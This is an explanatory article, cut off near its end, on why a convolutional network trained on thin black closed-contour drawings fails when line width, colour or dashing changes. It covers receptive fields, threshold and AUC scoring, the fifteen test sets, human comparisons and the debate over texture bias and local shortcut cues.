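# Why convolutional networks can fail when line width, line colour or dash pattern changes

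## How a convolutional network reads a line drawing

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and, through many rounds of simple arithmetic, turns it into an answer such as "cat" or "dog". An automatic process called training sets the constants in that arithmetic using labelled examples. These networks became the dominant method for image recognition in the 2010s. They can also sort simple line drawings, for instance into those that contain a closed contour (a line that returns to its starting point without a gap) and those that do not.

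A convolutional network that reads one style of line drawing well can fail on another. Line style here means the width, colour and dash pattern of the lines, as opposed to the shape they trace. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network that picked out closed contours almost without error, but its accuracy fell close to chance when the lines had a different width or colour, or were dashed. There are several competing explanations for this drop, and all of them concern how the network gets from the pixels to an answer.

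### From pixels to one number

A drawing from that experiment measures 256 by 256 pixels and shows a thin black line on a uniform grey background. The 2020 preprint of the same title explains that the experimenters drew each line 10 pixels thick on a larger canvas and then shrank the canvas, which left a line 2.5 pixels thick with slightly grey edges. The network receives the drawing as a table of brightness values, three per pixel (red, green and blue).

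The basic component of a convolutional network is the filter, a small square of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products to get the filter's response at that spot. It repeats this across the image with the same weights, and the responses form a new grid that shows where the image resembles the filter's pattern.

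For example, suppose grey pixels have the value 0 and black pixels −1, and a 3-by-3 filter has weights of +1 in its left column, −2 in its middle column and +1 in its right column. On blank grey, the response is 0. If a vertical black line one pixel wide lies under the middle column, the response is 3 × (−2) × (−1) = 6. If the line lies under the left column, the response is 3 × 1 × (−1) = −3. So the filter gives a high value where a thin dark vertical line is at its centre.

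The next step, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive responses unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The 6 stays 6 and the −3 becomes 0, so this filter's output no longer distinguishes the misplaced line from blank grey. Other filters may still distinguish them, and a real network has many filters.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, the network used in the closed-contour experiment. The design is old but still appears in new work, such as *An Integrated Vision-and-Language Pretraining (VLP) and Visual Question Answering (VQA) model* (2026), on the automatic analysis of inspection images. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, so a line 2.5 pixels thick fits inside one. The next 48 layers form 16 blocks of three, arranged in four stages, and a final output layer brings the total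 to fifty. Each block adds its result to its own input, a shortcut that makes very deep networks easier to train.

Filters in the later layers work on the maps that earlier layers produce rather than on pixels, so they can respond to combinations, such as a horizontal stroke that meets a vertical one. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes recognition in these networks as a weighted combination of many small, local filter responses, with no explicit record of contours or shapes.

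How much of the drawing can one of these later responses depend on? Each number in a map is called a unit, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define its receptive field as the region of the image that can affect its value. In ResNet-50's first layer that region is 7 pixels wide, which is hopeless for telling whether a contour 100 pixels across closes up. But the fields grow with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width as

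r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the filter width in layer l and s is each earlier layer's stride, the number of positions the filter moves at a time. Working through ResNet-50 with this formula gives 35 pixels at the end of the first stage of blocks, then 99, 291 and finally 483. The last figure, which matches their published table, is wider than the whole drawing.

The theoretical receptive field somewhat overstates the effective field, which is the area that substantially influences a unit. Luo and colleagues found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve, because central pixels reach the unit by many routes through the layers and pixels at the edge by few. In a plain stack of n similar layers, the theoretical width grows in proportion to n, but the effective width grows only with the square root of n. ResNet-style shortcuts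 shrink the effective field further, while training tends to enlarge it. Borowski and Funke wrote in the online magazine The Gradient in 2020 that they had expected networks to struggle with closed contours for much the same reason, since convolutions mostly handle local information. ResNet-50's theoretical field of 483 pixels makes it possible for the network to relate two distant ends of a line, but does not show that it learned to do so in training.

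The maps get coarser as they pass through the network. Early on, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and several later layers move their filters two positions at a time. An input 224 pixels wide, the standard size for ResNet-50, ends up as 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 units. The network then averages each map into a single number, which discards the information about where in the image a response occurred, so the responses must already encode any spatial relation that matters to the answer.

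The last layer multiplies each of the 2,048 averages by a weight, adds the products, and adds one more constant. In the closed-contour task, the result is a single number, which is compared with a decision threshold of 0 in the preprint's basic setup. Suppose outputs above the threshold count as "open" and outputs below it as "closed" (the choice is a convention). Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 has the same effect as subtracting 3 from the final constant, which changes one of the network's millions of numbers and none of its filters.

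### Photographs first, drawings second

Training starts from a set of weights, usually random. The network computes outputs for a batch of labelled images, and a standard procedure calculates which small change to each weight would have brought those outputs closer to the labels. The computer applies these changes and moves on to the next batch.

Researchers rarely train a network only on the task they care about. They start with one already trained on a large general collection (pretraining) and continue training it on the new task (fine-tuning). ResNet-50 is usually pretrained on ImageNet. He and colleagues used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, so their network ends in 1,000 outputs. Funke and colleagues replaced the last layer with one that had a single output, and let the weights of all layers change during ten passes through 14,000 drawings.

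The network therefore first learned the filters it uses to process a black line on grey from photographs, and fine-tuning then adjusted them. In the preprint's results on a separate set of 23 visual puzzles, starting from random weights, without this pretraining, reduced performance only slightly on nearly all the puzzles about spatial arrangement, but more on those that ask whether two shapes are identical.

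### What one line style cannot teach

After training, the network can be tested on new images. An in-distribution test uses images generated by the same procedure as the training images. An out-of-distribution test uses images generated by a different procedure, and the network gets no further training before the test.

A toy case from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, shows how much can hide between the two. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. On new images with the same layout the network did well. Once the stars and moons appeared in other positions it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned a rule about location. Shape would have worked too, and so would counting white pixels, since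 the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training images, and no in-distribution test can separate them. (That network was not convolutional. A convolutional one, Geirhos and colleagues note, could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

A contour is closed if its line returns to its start, whatever the line's width or colour. But every training drawing in the closed-contour experiment had black lines 2.5 pixels thick, so the rules "there is a closed line" and "there is a closed black line about 2.5 pixels thick" give the same answer on every training image. Training corrects the network based only on its outputs for those images, so it won't push a network that follows the second rule towards the first.

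Funke and colleagues randomly flipped their training images left to right and top to bottom and kept the labels. The training data therefore contained evidence that this kind of orientation is irrelevant, but no such evidence about line style. If the network still tolerates a white line, that tolerance has to come from the architecture, from the variety of colours and thicknesses in the pretraining photographs, or from luck.

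Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, make a methodological point about a related task, judging whether two shapes in an image are identical apart from position. A network that has learned the relation itself should recognise it in images whose pixels look quite different from those it was trained on. High scores on images generated in the same way as the training images don't show whether it can.

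A network that classifies a dashed ring as open is wrong by the experimenters' labels, but its mistake is more defensible than one caused by a change in line width or colour, such as a switch to white. Strictly speaking, a dashed line is full of gaps, and calling it closed relies on a drawing convention that people pick up but that nothing in the training set conveys. According to the preprint, the dashed contours were missing 20 evenly spaced pieces of 9 degrees each, or half the contour, while an ordinary open contour of the same curvy type was missing one piece of 60 degrees.

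### Two ways to score 50%

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly. When half the drawings are closed and half are open, random guessing gets 50% on average, which is the chance level. A network that labels every drawing "open" also gets 50%.

This ambiguity calls for a second score that doesn't depend on a threshold, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen open drawing gets a higher output than a randomly chosen closed one. As Google's *Classification* course page explains, 1.0 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, while a value below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly reversed, so swapping the two answers would beat chance.

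Here is an invented test with four closed and four open drawings, where outputs above 0 again count as "open".

| Situation | Outputs, closed | Outputs, open | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Best accuracy at any threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained line style | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| New style, outputs shifted | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 50% | 87.5% | 0.875 |
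| New style, outputs mixed up | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.5 |

In both new styles every output is above 0, so the network classifies all eight drawings as open and scores 50%. In the shifted case, however, the open drawing has the higher output in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 14/16 = 0.875, and a threshold of 3.5 would classify seven of the eight drawings correctly. In the mixed-up case the open drawing has the higher output in only 8 of the 16 pairs. The output no longer carries useful information about closure, and the 62.5% accuracy at the best threshold is luck in such a small sample.

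The shifted case occurs in practice. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) compares detectors of AI-made images. On one family of image generators, one detector had an AUC of 0.764 but an accuracy of only 50.4% at the usual fixed threshold. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, traced failures of this type to a shift in the detectors' outputs for fake images from unfamiliar generators. They recovered much of the accuracy by adding a single number to the output. Their derivation assumes that the shift is about the same for all the fakes, and a single number cannot correct a shift that varies a lot from image to image.

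Puebla and Bowers report AUC because the best threshold may differ from one set of test images to the next. Funke and colleagues used accuracy but chose a new threshold for each test set, trying 100 values across the range that held 95% of the outputs and keeping the best. This can raise accuracy slightly by chance, as in the bottom row of the table, but with 5,600 images per test set the increase should average less than one percentage point, by a rough calculation. A badly placed threshold therefore doesn't explain their near-chance scores. The two measures also constrain each other, so if the best threshold gives only 55% accuracy on balanced classes, the AUC cannot be higher than 0.595.

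Two possibilities remain after the threshold is retuned. The outputs might rank the drawings backwards, which would give an AUC well below 0.5 and cannot be fixed by moving the threshold. Or the earlier layers might still separate open from closed drawings in the new style, while the final weighted sum, fitted to black lines, does not detect the difference. Accuracy and AUC use only the network's final output, so neither can show which layer lost the information.

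## The closed-contour experiment and its fifteen test sets

People can tell at a glance whether a line closes up, and vision scientists attribute this to contour integration, the joining of separate line pieces into one continuous contour across the image. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* (the preprint's first title), expected a convolutional network to struggle with this task, but theirs was almost perfect. To find out what it had learned, they changed the drawings in fifteen ways, including changes to line style, and tested it again.

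### How the program builds a drawing

Each drawing contains one main contour, which is either closed or open, and 10 to 25 flankers, which are extra lines added as distractors. To draw the main contour, the program picks between three and nine directions at random from a centre point, places a corner at a random distance of up to 128 pixels along each, and connects neighbouring corners with straight segments. For an open contour, it places two corners 20 to 50 pixels apart along one of the directions and doesn't join them to each other.

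A triangle might have corners 60, 80 and 70 pixels from the centre. An open version could keep the last two corners and replace the first with two points in the same direction, 60 and 90 pixels out. This leaves a gap of 30 pixels, twelve times the line width. The program discards any shape in which a corner comes within 10 pixels of a line it doesn't belong to, so no contour comes close to touching itself by accident.

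Each flanker consists of one or two straight segments, each 32 to 64 pixels long. Two segments in the same flanker have equal length and meet at an angle of at least 45 degrees. Flankers never close, so a closed drawing contains one closed line among many open ones, and an open drawing contains only open lines.

A network could tell the classes apart by differences unrelated to closure, such as the number of lines or the amount of black. To limit this, Funke and colleagues generated the drawings in pairs, one closed and one open, with the same flankers and only the main contour changed. The training set included one drawing from each pair, and the test sets included both. The pairing did not remove every such difference, since a network restricted to small patches of the image still did well on the task.

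### Three mistakes in 5,600

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 took roughly 2,200 weight updates, each using 64 drawings, all in a single line style. The network reached 99.95% accuracy on new drawings made in the same way. That would mean about three mistakes in 5,600 images, the size of the other test sets.

Before feeding each drawing to the network, the experimenters rescaled its pixel values so that all images had the same mean and the same standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around the mean).

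### Fifteen changes without further training

The table below lists the fifteen sets, numbered as in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*; the preprint's first version numbers them differently. In both versions, the accuracy for each set and the three new line widths appear only in a figure. The last column gives the broad levels that both versions use to describe the results in their text.

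| Set | What changed | What stayed as in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth, curvy contour 100 pixels across; no flankers | Line style | High |
| 2 | Curvy contour, with a closed but dashed contour as an extra flanker | Line style of the main contour | High |
| 3 | Curvy contour 50 pixels across; no flankers | Line style | High |
| 4 | No flankers | Line style, polygon shapes | High |
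| 5 | Main contour with more than nine segments | Line style, flankers | High |
| 6 | Two-segment flankers with one long and one short segment | Line style, main contour | High |
| 7 | Curvy contour, with one to four open curvy contours as flankers | Line style | High |
| 8 | Curvy contour 150 pixels across; no flankers | Line style | Moderate fall |
| 9 | Line pixels all fully black, without the soft grey edges | Line colour, polygon shapes, flankers | Reduced |
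| 10 | Different line width | Line colour, polygon shapes, flankers | Near chance |
| 11 | Different line colour | Polygon shapes, flankers | Near chance |
| 12 | White line between two black ones, 4.5 pixels thick in total | Polygon shapes, flankers | Near chance |
| 13 | Different line width | Line colour, polygon shapes, flankers | Near chance |
| 14 | Different line width | Line colour, polygon shapes, flankers | Near chance |
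| 15 | Dashed, curvy contour; no flankers | Line colour, width of the dashes | Near chance |

In her doctoral dissertation, *Visual Processing and Latent Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Funke (2023) notes that the network coped with changes the team had considered challenging, such as the switch from polygons to smooth curves, but failed on seemingly easy ones. The network did well on seven of sets 1 to 8, in which the main contour has the trained line style, including its soft grey edges. It did not do well on any of sets 9 to 15, in which the main contour has a different line style.

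*The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, a short conference paper by Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019), reported this result before the 2020 paper. Its ResNet-50 network handled curvy lines and unfamiliar flankers but not other line colours or thicknesses. However, each paper describes only one trained network. Networks that perform alike on the training style can still differ on other styles, so a few repeated training runs would have shown how consistent this pattern is.

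The new lines must have caused the drop on sets 10 to 14, because the program drew the same kinds of polygon and flanker as in the training images. The result for set 12 can't be put down to colour alone, because its triple line is also almost twice as thick as the original. Unlike the training images, set 15 has curvy, dashed contours without flankers. The network did well on sets 1 and 3, which are also curvy and have no flankers, so the dashes are the remaining explanation for the drop on set 15.

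Sets 2 and 15 treat closed dashed contours differently. Every drawing in set 2 contains one as a distractor, so the correct answer depends only on the solid contour, whereas in set 15 a closed dashed contour counts as closed. Someone who answers "closed" for any drawing with a closed contour, solid or dashed, would give that answer for every drawing in set 2 and score 50%. Someone who never counts dashed contours as closed would do well on set 2 but score 50% on set 15, which is the pattern the network produced. Passing both tests would require a graded output that rises with the number of closed contours, and a different threshold for each test.

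Gaps in the training images were at least 20 pixels wide. In a dashed circle 50 to 100 pixels across, the default size for curvy contours, each 9-degree gap is about 4 to 8 pixels wide. That is between no gap and the narrowest gap labelled "open" in training.

Set 8 is the only set in the trained line style on which accuracy fell. Large shapes were not new to the network, since the corners of the training polygons could lie up to 128 pixels from the centre, so the size of the contours may not fully explain the drop. The width of the gap may also have contributed. An open curvy contour lacks a 60-degree piece, and in a plain circle the straight distance across such a gap equals the radius, which gives 25, 50 and 75 pixels for sets 3, 1 and 8 (the wobble of the real contours changes these figures somewhat). Only the 75-pixel gap falls outside the training range of 20 to 50 pixels.

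The lines change least in set 9. The shapes, flankers and colour are the same as in the training set, and the lines are about as wide. The only difference is that pixels along the edges are either black or background instead of various shades of grey. A person would see a slightly jagged line. The network's accuracy dropped noticeably, though not to chance, which suggests that what it had learned depended partly on the exact brightness profile across the line. A rule about closure would not depend on that profile. Set 9 alone doesn't show whether the dependence lies in the first layer's filters or in later layers.

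Rescaling the pixel values changes the contrast of thicker lines, but probably not enough to explain why accuracy fell to chance. If the experimenters rescaled each image separately, as their description suggests, thicker lines increase the spread of the pixel values, and dividing by a larger spread makes the lines fainter. By a rough estimate, lines cover 6% of a training drawing, and doubling their width would reduce their contrast after rescaling by about a quarter. Removing the flankers has a larger effect in the opposite direction, roughly doubling the contrast, yet the network still did well on set 4, which has no flankers. However, the network might tolerate stronger lines better than fainter ones. Rescaling cannot turn white lines into black ones, because it keeps them brighter than the background.

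The preprint's first version includes one more test, which the main text of the journal article omits. Funke and colleagues used a standard method to search for small pixel changes that would make the network give the wrong answer on a drawing, and changes that people could hardly see were enough. Image-recognition networks are generally vulnerable to this kind of attack, so the result is little evidence about line style in particular. It does show that a network with 99.95% accuracy on ordinary drawings can still be very sensitive to details that have no bearing on closure.

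### What the threshold search rules out

Choosing a new threshold for each test set, as Funke and colleagues did, corrects any shift that is common to all drawings. It also copes with a new style that stretches or squeezes the outputs. Let s(x) be the network's output for a drawing x in the trained style, and suppose that its output for the same drawing in the new style is

s′(x) = a · s(x) + c

with a positive a. The drawings keep their order, so a threshold of c restores the original accuracy of 99.95%. The six near-chance sets show that nothing of the sort happened.

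The search cannot correct a shift that differs from drawing to drawing. Suppose that, in some new style, every flanker adds 1 to the output, while the main contour adds 0.5 if it is open and subtracts 0.5 if it is closed. If the number of flankers is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 25, the outputs for the two classes overlap almost completely, and the best threshold is only 53% accurate. Yet the output for every open drawing is exactly 1 higher than the output for its closed twin, which has the same flankers, so comparing the twins would identify the open drawing in every pair.

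This example is invented, but the experiment's design would allow the comparison. The test sets contain both members of each pair, so one would only need to count how often the open member gets the higher output. A share far from 50% on the white or thick lines would mean that closure still affects the network's output but something else in the drawing outweighs it. A share near 50% would mean that the final output no longer distinguishes open from closed contours. The published accuracies do not separate these cases, and the difference matters for every explanation of the failure.

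"Near chance" could also describe an accuracy slightly better than guessing. The Gradient reports an accuracy of almost 50% for changed colour or thickness. With 5,600 drawings, random guessing at a fixed threshold would score between 48.7% and 51.3% in 19 out of 20 cases. The threshold search raises scores slightly, but even so, a result of 54% would mean that the network's output carried some information about the right answer, though too little to be useful in practice.

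### How people did on black and white lines

Funke and colleagues also tested people. In each trial, a participant saw one closed and one open drawing in random order, each for 100 milliseconds, separated by a blank grey screen for 300 milliseconds. The participant then had 1.2 seconds to indicate which drawing contained the closed contour. The two drawings were never a matched pair, so their main contours could differ in shape as well as in closure. There were 19 participants according to the text, or 20 according to a figure caption. None knew the purpose of the study, and each completed five blocks of 100 trials.

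Participants chose correctly in 88.39% of trials with black lines and 90.52% with white lines, where guessing would give 50%. The standard errors are 2.96 and 1.58 percentage points, so the small advantage for white could easily be chance. If these errors were calculated across 19 participants, the standard deviation for black lines was about 13 points, which means people varied a good deal.

An earlier version of the test gave a similar result. In a conference abstract, *Comparing the ability of humans and DNNs to recognise closed contours*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2018) report 92% for black lines on grey and 96% for light ones. The difference was larger when photographs filled the background (71% for dark lines and 82% for light ones), because dark lines were hard to pick out from the dark parts of the photographs.

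The same abstract reports a result for an older network, VGG-19, that seems hard to reconcile with the later failure. The researchers kept the filters VGG-19 had learned from photographs and trained only a new output stage. It scored 91% on black lines and 88% on light ones. The abstract does not specify whether the images used to train the output stage included light lines. If they did, the filters from photographs carried enough information to judge closure in either colour, at least in VGG-19, and ResNet-50's trouble with a new colour would have more to do with fine-tuning on black lines alone. If they did not, VGG-19 generalised to a new line colour, which ResNet-50 failed to do.

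People's scores and the network's accuracy are not on the same scale, because participants compared two drawings while the network judged one at a time. The network's equivalent of the human score is the AUC, which also compares one open drawing with one closed one. A network with a best accuracy of 55% has an AUC of at most 0.595, so it would choose correctly in at most 59.5% of the human trials. That is still far below 90%, so the difference in format cannot explain the gap on white lines.

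The human scores can also be converted to accuracy on single drawings. If perceptual noise follows a bell curve with the same spread for both classes, as textbooks usually assume, people who choose correctly between two drawings 88.39% of the time would classify about 80% of single drawings correctly. For white lines, the figure is about 82%. So the network was far better than people on the kind of lines it was trained on. However, people saw the drawings for only 100 milliseconds, a limit the network didn't have, and they would presumably make fewer errors with a longer look.

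The human test on white lines was closer to a test after brief retraining than to an out-of-distribution test. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. The first time they met a new line colour, they also did 48 practice trials, so they saw 96 drawings in that colour, with the answers, before the scored trials began. The network was given no such drawings before testing. It was adjusted only by the threshold search, which used the correct answers for each test set but could change just one number.

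A reader might doubt that practice explains much of the human result. This doubt has some merit, because people arrive at the laboratory having already seen chalk on blackboards and ink on paper.

 Practice may have added little to that experience, but the experiment cannot show how much, because nobody saw white lines without it.

The other failed sets have no human scores. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* assumes that people would do well on every variant. This is hard to doubt for thicker or thinner lines, but less obvious for dashed contours shown for 100 milliseconds, where a participant has to ignore twenty small gaps and notice one large one. A fair comparison would either show people each new style without practice or feedback, or give the network 96 labelled drawings in the new style before testing it, and Funke and colleagues report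 neither.

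## The explanation from local cues and texture

A program could sort the drawings into open and closed without following a whole contour, as long as some small detail distinguishes the two. If ResNet-50 did this, its 99.95% accuracy is not evidence of contour integration. We would also expect it to fail on thick, white and dashed lines, because it would have learned the fine detail of thin black drawings rather than their shapes.

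People often sum up this failure as "the network relied on texture". That phrase can mean several things, which lead to different predictions about how the network will respond when the line style changes.

### What counts as texture

The usual definition of texture for networks comes from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015). *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind this definition to earlier work by the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who proposed that people perceive texture through local correlations between image features.

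Gatys and colleagues pass an image through a trained network and take the maps from one layer. Let Fᵢₖ be the response of filter i at position k. For every pair of filters i and j, they multiply the two responses at each position and add up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ

The resulting table is called a Gram matrix. Dividing by the number of positions turns each sum into an average. A large entry means that two features tend to occur in the same places, wherever those places are in the image.

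In an invented drawing with four positions, filter A responds to line ends and filter B to short edges. If A's responses are 1, 0, 1, 0 and B's are 1, 0, 0, 1, the Gram matrix entry for the pair is 1, because one line end lies on a short edge. In a second drawing, A's responses are the same but B's are 0, 1, 0, 1, so the entry is 0. Both drawings contain two line ends and two short edges, so they differ in their Gram matrices but not in simple counts. Shuffling the four positions in the same way for both filters does not change the Gram matrix.

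Gatys and colleagues showed what such statistics capture by starting from an image of random noise and adjusting its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a given image. For natural textures, the result was almost indistinguishable from the original. For a photograph of ordinary objects, the result kept small pieces of the scene but lost their arrangement. The pieces grew larger when the match included deeper layers, whose units have larger receptive fields.

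A statistic that ignores position can still depend on shape. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions, and the units in those maps have theoretical receptive fields wider than the whole drawing. In principle, the average could encode the presence of a closed contour somewhere in the image. The texture explanation is therefore definite only if the features it refers to are small compared with the contour.

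These statistics also only partly match human ideas of texture. De Paolis and colleagues grouped 5,640 texture images by their Gram matrices in twelve networks and compared the groups with 47 categories based on human judgements, such as "striped" and "woven". The best-matching grouping captured about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the categories.

A local cue is a single feature, visible in a small patch, that indicates the right answer. It is more specific than a texture statistic, but adding up the evidence for a local cue over the whole image produces a simple texture statistic. Line style is distinct from both. If every line turns white, the responses of many early filters change, and so do their statistics, but a local cue such as a line end on a short edge is still present.

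### What photographs suggested about these networks

The suspicion that networks rely on texture came from work on photographs. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two ImageNet-trained networks on 40 outline drawings of animals and objects. Neither network's first choice was correct for any drawing. VGG-19, the better of the two, often labelled the drawings "envelope", perhaps because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark marks on white.

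Baker and colleagues then cut up six solid black silhouettes and rearranged the parts. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label among its top five for five of the six, while people who saw the scrambled shapes for one second named only 23% correctly. When the silhouettes were given jagged edges instead, people still recognised them well, but the network did not. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks use local shape, such as the curve of a short stretch of outline, and have no access to global shape. This explanation does not require the networks to rely on texture.

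The claim that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings chose the shape about 81% of the time, so the preference for texture was not built into the architecture.

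In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge showed that a network can classify many ImageNet images correctly using only small patches. They changed ResNet-50 so that its last units had receptive fields of at most 33 by 33 pixels, and called the result BagNet-33. It computes evidence for each category from each patch and averages it over the image. The right category was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues report 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

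BagNet-33 ignores how patches relate to one another. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. They also tested whether ordinary networks behave similarly, by masking patches one at a time and then together. If distant patches do not interact, the effects of masking them separately add up to the effect of masking them together. The effects nearly added up in VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. ResNet-50 may therefore combine distant parts of an image in ways that BagNet-33 cannot.

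Later work has weakened the case for a built-in preference for texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture and found that the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The choice of augmentation affected the preference much more than the architecture. Even networks that usually classified by texture could carry information about shape in their hidden layers.

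In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected to the mixed images because the texture filled the background as well as the object, and often brought colour and pieces of outline with it. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. With texture smoothed away, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. With the image cut into a six-by-six grid and the tiles shuffled, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues took this as evidence that the network relies heavily on local shape. With a newer training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images.

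The tiles in that test are about 37 pixels wide, close to the size of BagNet-33's patches. Shuffling them should have had less effect on a network that only collected evidence from much smaller patches. But shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, and smoothing does not remove all texture. The result also seems to conflict with one from Brendel and Bethge, who scrambled images by matching Gram matrices and found that VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The two results may be compatible, because Brendel and Bethge used a different network and a scrambling method that does not create tile edges.

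Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a mixed image contained. They built a test that shows shape and texture in separate, clearly recognisable images. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the mixed images and 0.49 on the new test. However, the new score measures how well a network can use each kind of information on its own, and does not show which it would rely on when the two conflict.

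Given this debate, a general texture bias is a poor starting assumption for the line drawings, but local shape, such as a line end on a short edge, remains a serious candidate explanation. In any case, fine-tuning changed all of ResNet-50's weights, so the network's earlier behaviour on photographs can only suggest how it processed the drawings.

### BagNet-33 finds a giveaway

Funke and colleagues tested the local-cue explanation by fine-tuning BagNet-33 on the closed-contour task. They trained it for 100 rounds, with new drawings in each, and kept the weights from the best round. BagNet-33 reached close to 90% accuracy, even though it cannot join line pieces across more than 33 pixels and most of the contours are far larger.

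BagNet-33 computes a separate value for each patch, so the researchers could plot these values as a heatmap over the drawing. Most patches had values near zero. Open drawings had many more patches that counted as evidence for "open", and the heatmaps showed that a line end on a short edge was a sign that a drawing was open.

This cue is a by-product of how the program draws. Flankers have line ends too, but their segments are at least 32 pixels long. The main contour has no such minimum, so the edge next to its gap can be much shorter. A patch with a line end 15 pixels from a corner, for example, must show an open main contour, except in the rare case where the image border cuts a flanker short. Giving both members of a pair the same flankers could not remove the cue, because it lies in the main contour.

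The short edge at the gap may not explain all of BagNet-33's accuracy. If this cue were the only evidence available and never appeared in closed drawings, the network would correctly classify every closed drawing but only those open drawings that contain the cue. To reach 90% accuracy overall, it would need to find the cue in 80% of open drawings. Funke and colleagues write only that the cue was often present, so BagNet-33 may have used other small clues as well.

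This is the best evidence for the local-cue explanation, because it shows that most of the task does not require contour integration. Tiny pixel changes also flipped ResNet-50's answers, which Funke and colleagues took as a sign that it had not properly integrated the contours, but this is much weaker evidence.

### From a failed test to a claim about texture

BagNet-33 shows what a network could do, whereas the failures on new line styles concern what ResNet-50 did. To get from those failures to texture, one needs an argument like this:

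1. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to near chance when only the line style changed.
2. A network that joined line pieces into contours would have kept its accuracy.
3. A network that does not join line pieces into contours must rely on local cues or texture statistics.
4. Therefore, ResNet-50 relied on local cues or texture statistics.

The fall in accuracy is well established for the one network that Funke and colleagues describe, at least for width and colour. It is much less certain that a network that integrates contours would have stayed accurate after the change. A network might first detect thin black lines and then join them correctly. If thick or white lines do not trigger the detection stage, the joining stage receives no lines to join, and accuracy falls even though the network does integrate contours drawn in thin black lines.

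Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did badly on edge drawings, but they did not treat this as proof of a texture preference, because networks also tend to fail on images that look very different from their training images. They created the mixed images partly to avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call "the latency problem". If changing something other than shape lowers accuracy, the network may still have captured shape but be unable to use it under the new conditions.

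VGG-19 had the right label among its top five answers for 20 of 40 black silhouettes on white, but for only 9 when the same silhouettes were red and 7 when they were white on black. None of the silhouettes had any surface pattern, so the drop shows that colour affects the network's answers, but not that the network recognised the black ones by texture.

The third step leaves out rules that use more than a 33-pixel patch but less than a complete contour. The way the images are drawn allows at least one such rule. An open main contour has three or more segments, while a flanker has one or two. So if a line has a free end and at least two corners, it must be the main contour, and the drawing must be open. Checking this can mean following a line for well over 100 pixels, which is too far for a local cue, but it never requires finding a closed contour. A network with large receptive fields could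 use this rule to score almost perfectly on the trained style. Nobody has shown that ResNet-50 did, but the argument depends on excluding such rules, which it cannot do.

The local-cue explanation also requires the new line style to disrupt the cue. Thicker lines do not remove short edges, and white lines have just as many ends as black ones. A network that recognised a line end on a short edge in any style would have done as well on white lines as on black ones. To explain the failures on width and colour, we must also assume that ResNet-50 could recognise the cue only in thin black lines. But the same limitation could just as easily make a network that integrates contours fail, so the failures themselves do not favour the local-cue explanation.

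### Counting line ends

A simpler local strategy would be to count line ends, since an open contour has two and a closed one has none. The published papers do not report how well this would work, but it is easy to calculate from the drawing rules.

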